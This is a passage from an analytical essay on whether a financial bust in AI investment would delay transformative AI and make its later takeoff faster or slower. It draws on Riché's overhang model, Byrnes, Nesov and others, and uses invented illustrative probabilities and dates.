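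An invented example shows how to separate what a bust reveals from what it causes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that current methods fall short of transformative AI, and that the chance of a bust is 25% if they do and 10% if they don't. Suppose also that the chance of a fast takeoff is 40% if takeoff needs a new method and 10% if it doesn't, and that a bust changes neither figure. Then the chance of a bust (b) is 16%. The chance of a fast takeoff is 21% without a bust (f), 29% with one (F), and 22% overall.

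In this example, news of a bust would raise the chance of a fast takeoff from 22% to 29%, because it would be evidence that current methods fall short. The possibility of a bust doesn't raise the 22%, which already includes the chance that current methods fall short and would be the same if busts never happened. For anyone who has already allowed for that chance, only the part of F − f that a bust would cause adds to the estimate. Some of the 3 points in the main example may therefore be double counted.

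Steven Byrnes would probably put F and f almost equal. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that the new kind of AI he expects could be trained on something like a single gaming graphics card. He thinks taking it from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would require at most 30 person-years of research and between zero and two years of real time. Cheaper chips and larger training budgets would make little difference for such a system, so Byrnes can expect a fast takeoff with or without a bust.

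A new method also doesn't have to be as radical as the one Byrnes has in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't put AGI far in the future, because the delay depends on how new the paradigm has to be. Its list of landmark discoveries includes the Transformer in 2017, the training methods behind chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. If the missing method is as modest as the last two, labs could probably add it to existing models. A bust caused by the limits of current methods could then end within a few years and lead to fairly steady progress.

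People living through a bust would have some clues about its cause. If larger training runs stopped producing better models, the likely problem would be AI methods. If models kept improving and customers kept queuing for chips while lenders withdrew, the problem would be finance. The troubles of autumn 2026 look more like a finance problem, since neoclouds are short of money but not of customers. A bust that grew out of those troubles would be weak evidence that AI needs a new method.

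### Could a bust slow takeoff instead?

A boom adds chips that a powerful new AI could use immediately. If capacity kept doubling every seven months, the rate Newman gives in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, three more years of boom would multiply the world's AI computing capacity by 35. If a new algorithm appeared then, its developers could run up to 35 times as many copies of the new AI as they could if capacity had stood still. A bust could therefore leave less hardware available when the algorithm appeared, even if each chip had become cheaper.

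Maxime Riché built a simple model of this trade-off in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. He adds the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency to get capability, which is the logarithm of effective compute as defined here. Each of the three has a fixed amount of room for improvement, which he calls an overhang. Before takeoff, developers use up about 4% of each remaining overhang per year. Takeoff starts when capability reaches the equivalent of 10³⁶ operations, and developers then use up the rest far faster.

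Takeoff starts at a fixed level of AI capability, so using more of one overhang beforehand leaves more of the others. If heavy spending gets AI to that level early, researchers will have made less progress on software by then. Software has more room for improvement than anything else in the model, and AI researchers can improve it faster than anyone can build data centres. Heavy spending before takeoff therefore leaves more room for a rapid rise afterwards.

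Riché adds a second effect from running copies of the new AI. A lab that spends 100 times as much on training needs a computer that can later run ten times as many copies of the finished model. He also assumes that 100 times as many copies do only ten times as much research. Under these assumptions, the speed of software progress during takeoff is proportional to the fourth root of investment.

He then compared his baseline with a case in which developers use up the investment overhang three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Riché warns that the direction of the change matters more than the numbers, many of which he chose somewhat arbitrarily. Without the effect of extra copies, the speed rose only from 25.5 to 28, so most of the result depends on that effect. He concedes that he may have overestimated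 it, because AI that reasons at length or works in teams takes more computation to run, so developers could run fewer copies.

By Riché's formula, if a bust left training budgets at a quarter of their old level when takeoff began, software progress during takeoff would be about 29% slower. This applies only if transformative AI arrives while budgets are still low. Riché also considers long timelines, in which spending reaches its maximum before takeoff regardless of what happens earlier, so extra early investment doesn't affect takeoff speed. A bust followed by a full recovery would similarly make little difference.

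A bust would also slow progress on software, and Riché finds that a pause in software progress makes takeoff faster, because it leaves more improvements for AI to find. In his model, takeoff after a bust is therefore slower if researchers reach the point where takeoff starts mostly through better algorithms, but could be faster if they get there mostly through better chips.

One commenter objected to Riché's assumption that the room for more spending is fixed, arguing that it doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips. Spending heavily now would therefore give that room less time to grow. A bust would weaken this objection because the world's spending on chips would stop growing too.

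Other models offer some support for Riché. When he increased the growth of investment in Davidson's model, takeoff sped up there too, though he didn't think this was enough to show his own model was right. AI Futures Project finds that in some simulations, AI self-improvement stalls and can't reach superintelligence until developers get more compute. A chip shortage after a bust would make that wait longer.

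Riché measures only the explosive phase, after AI can do more than about 90% of cognitive work, while Christiano's slow takeoff concerns what happens earlier. A comment on *Taboo "compute overhang"* similarly distinguishes overhangs before AGI from those after it. There is an overhang before AGI if labs could reach AGI without first enlarging their training runs as far as they can. The overhang after AGI is how much more intelligence better algorithms could get from the same compute. A bust could increase the first and reduce the second, in which case AI would become powerful with less economic build-up but then improve itself more slowly.

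### How could each side reply?

People who expect a slow takeoff can answer that a bust would cut training budgets without ending them. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post about a bubble, expected the compute behind the best models to grow by 200 to 400 times by 2031, and thought a bust might reduce that by a factor of three. Google and other survivors could hire the failed companies' researchers and buy their nearly finished data centres. If Nesov is right, restoring the lost spending would triple compute, a smaller increase than labs made in each year of the boom.

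People who expect a slow takeoff can also expect a gradual recovery from a bust. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that even in normal times, investors prefer to pay for one expansion at a time. Newman thinks AI would probably keep advancing even through a serious recession, because so many companies are competing to develop it.

People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that a new algorithm could get around both obstacles, since labs could try it on the chips they already had. They can add that a visible trend doesn't guarantee much warning. *Agreements Have a Clock* models an 18-month takeoff in which AI makes the first half of its progress in about 15 months and the second half in 3, even with no interruption.

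AI is already widely used, so its economic effects wouldn't start again from nothing after a bust. This supports the case for a slow takeoff, although those effects are still far smaller than a slow takeoff requires. But wide use could also weaken the case by making a later jump in capabilities spread faster, because a company that had already connected AI to its software could switch to a much better model within days.

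The point about budgets is the strongest of these replies, because budgets limit the jump however long the bust lasts. A new algorithm could still make takeoff fast, but that could also happen without a bust, so this possibility raises both f and F.

### Would AI arrive later, rise faster, or both?

A bust could change both the date of transformative AI and the speed of the rise towards it. These invented dates show the difference:

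| | Rise begins | Transformative AI arrives | Length of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 2030 | 2034 | 4 years |
| Bust, faster rise | 2034 | 2036 | 2 years |
| Bust, slower rise | 2034 | 2040 | 6 years |

In the middle row, people get two more years before transformative AI but two fewer years to watch it develop. Whether they would welcome that bust depends on whether they care about a later date or a slower takeoff.

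A bust seems more certain to delay AI progress than to make it faster later. Todd wrote in 2024 that a 50% fall in AI share prices might lengthen his timelines by a couple of years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects a four-year delay before AI can do month-long tasks, based on a slowdown much milder than a bust. Neither estimate implies that AI capabilities would then rise faster.

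In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg and Shulman expected a later takeoff to be more abrupt because hardware would keep piling up while researchers looked for the missing insight. They thought the search would be slow whatever its budget, since 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. But they describe a delay caused by the difficulty of the problem, during which chipmakers carry on as usual. A lack of money would slow the chipmakers too. Riché also thinks the cause of the timing matters. He accepts that an early takeoff may be gentler, but thinks that bringing it forward by spending more would make it faster.

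The extra years would also be less useful after a bust than after a deliberate pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that safety research continues during a pause, and in its model one year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A bust would reduce funding for safety research too. Todd points out that many of the field's donors hold AI shares, and that people who had warned about AI might look like alarmists for a while. Fewer people could therefore be working on safety during the extra years.
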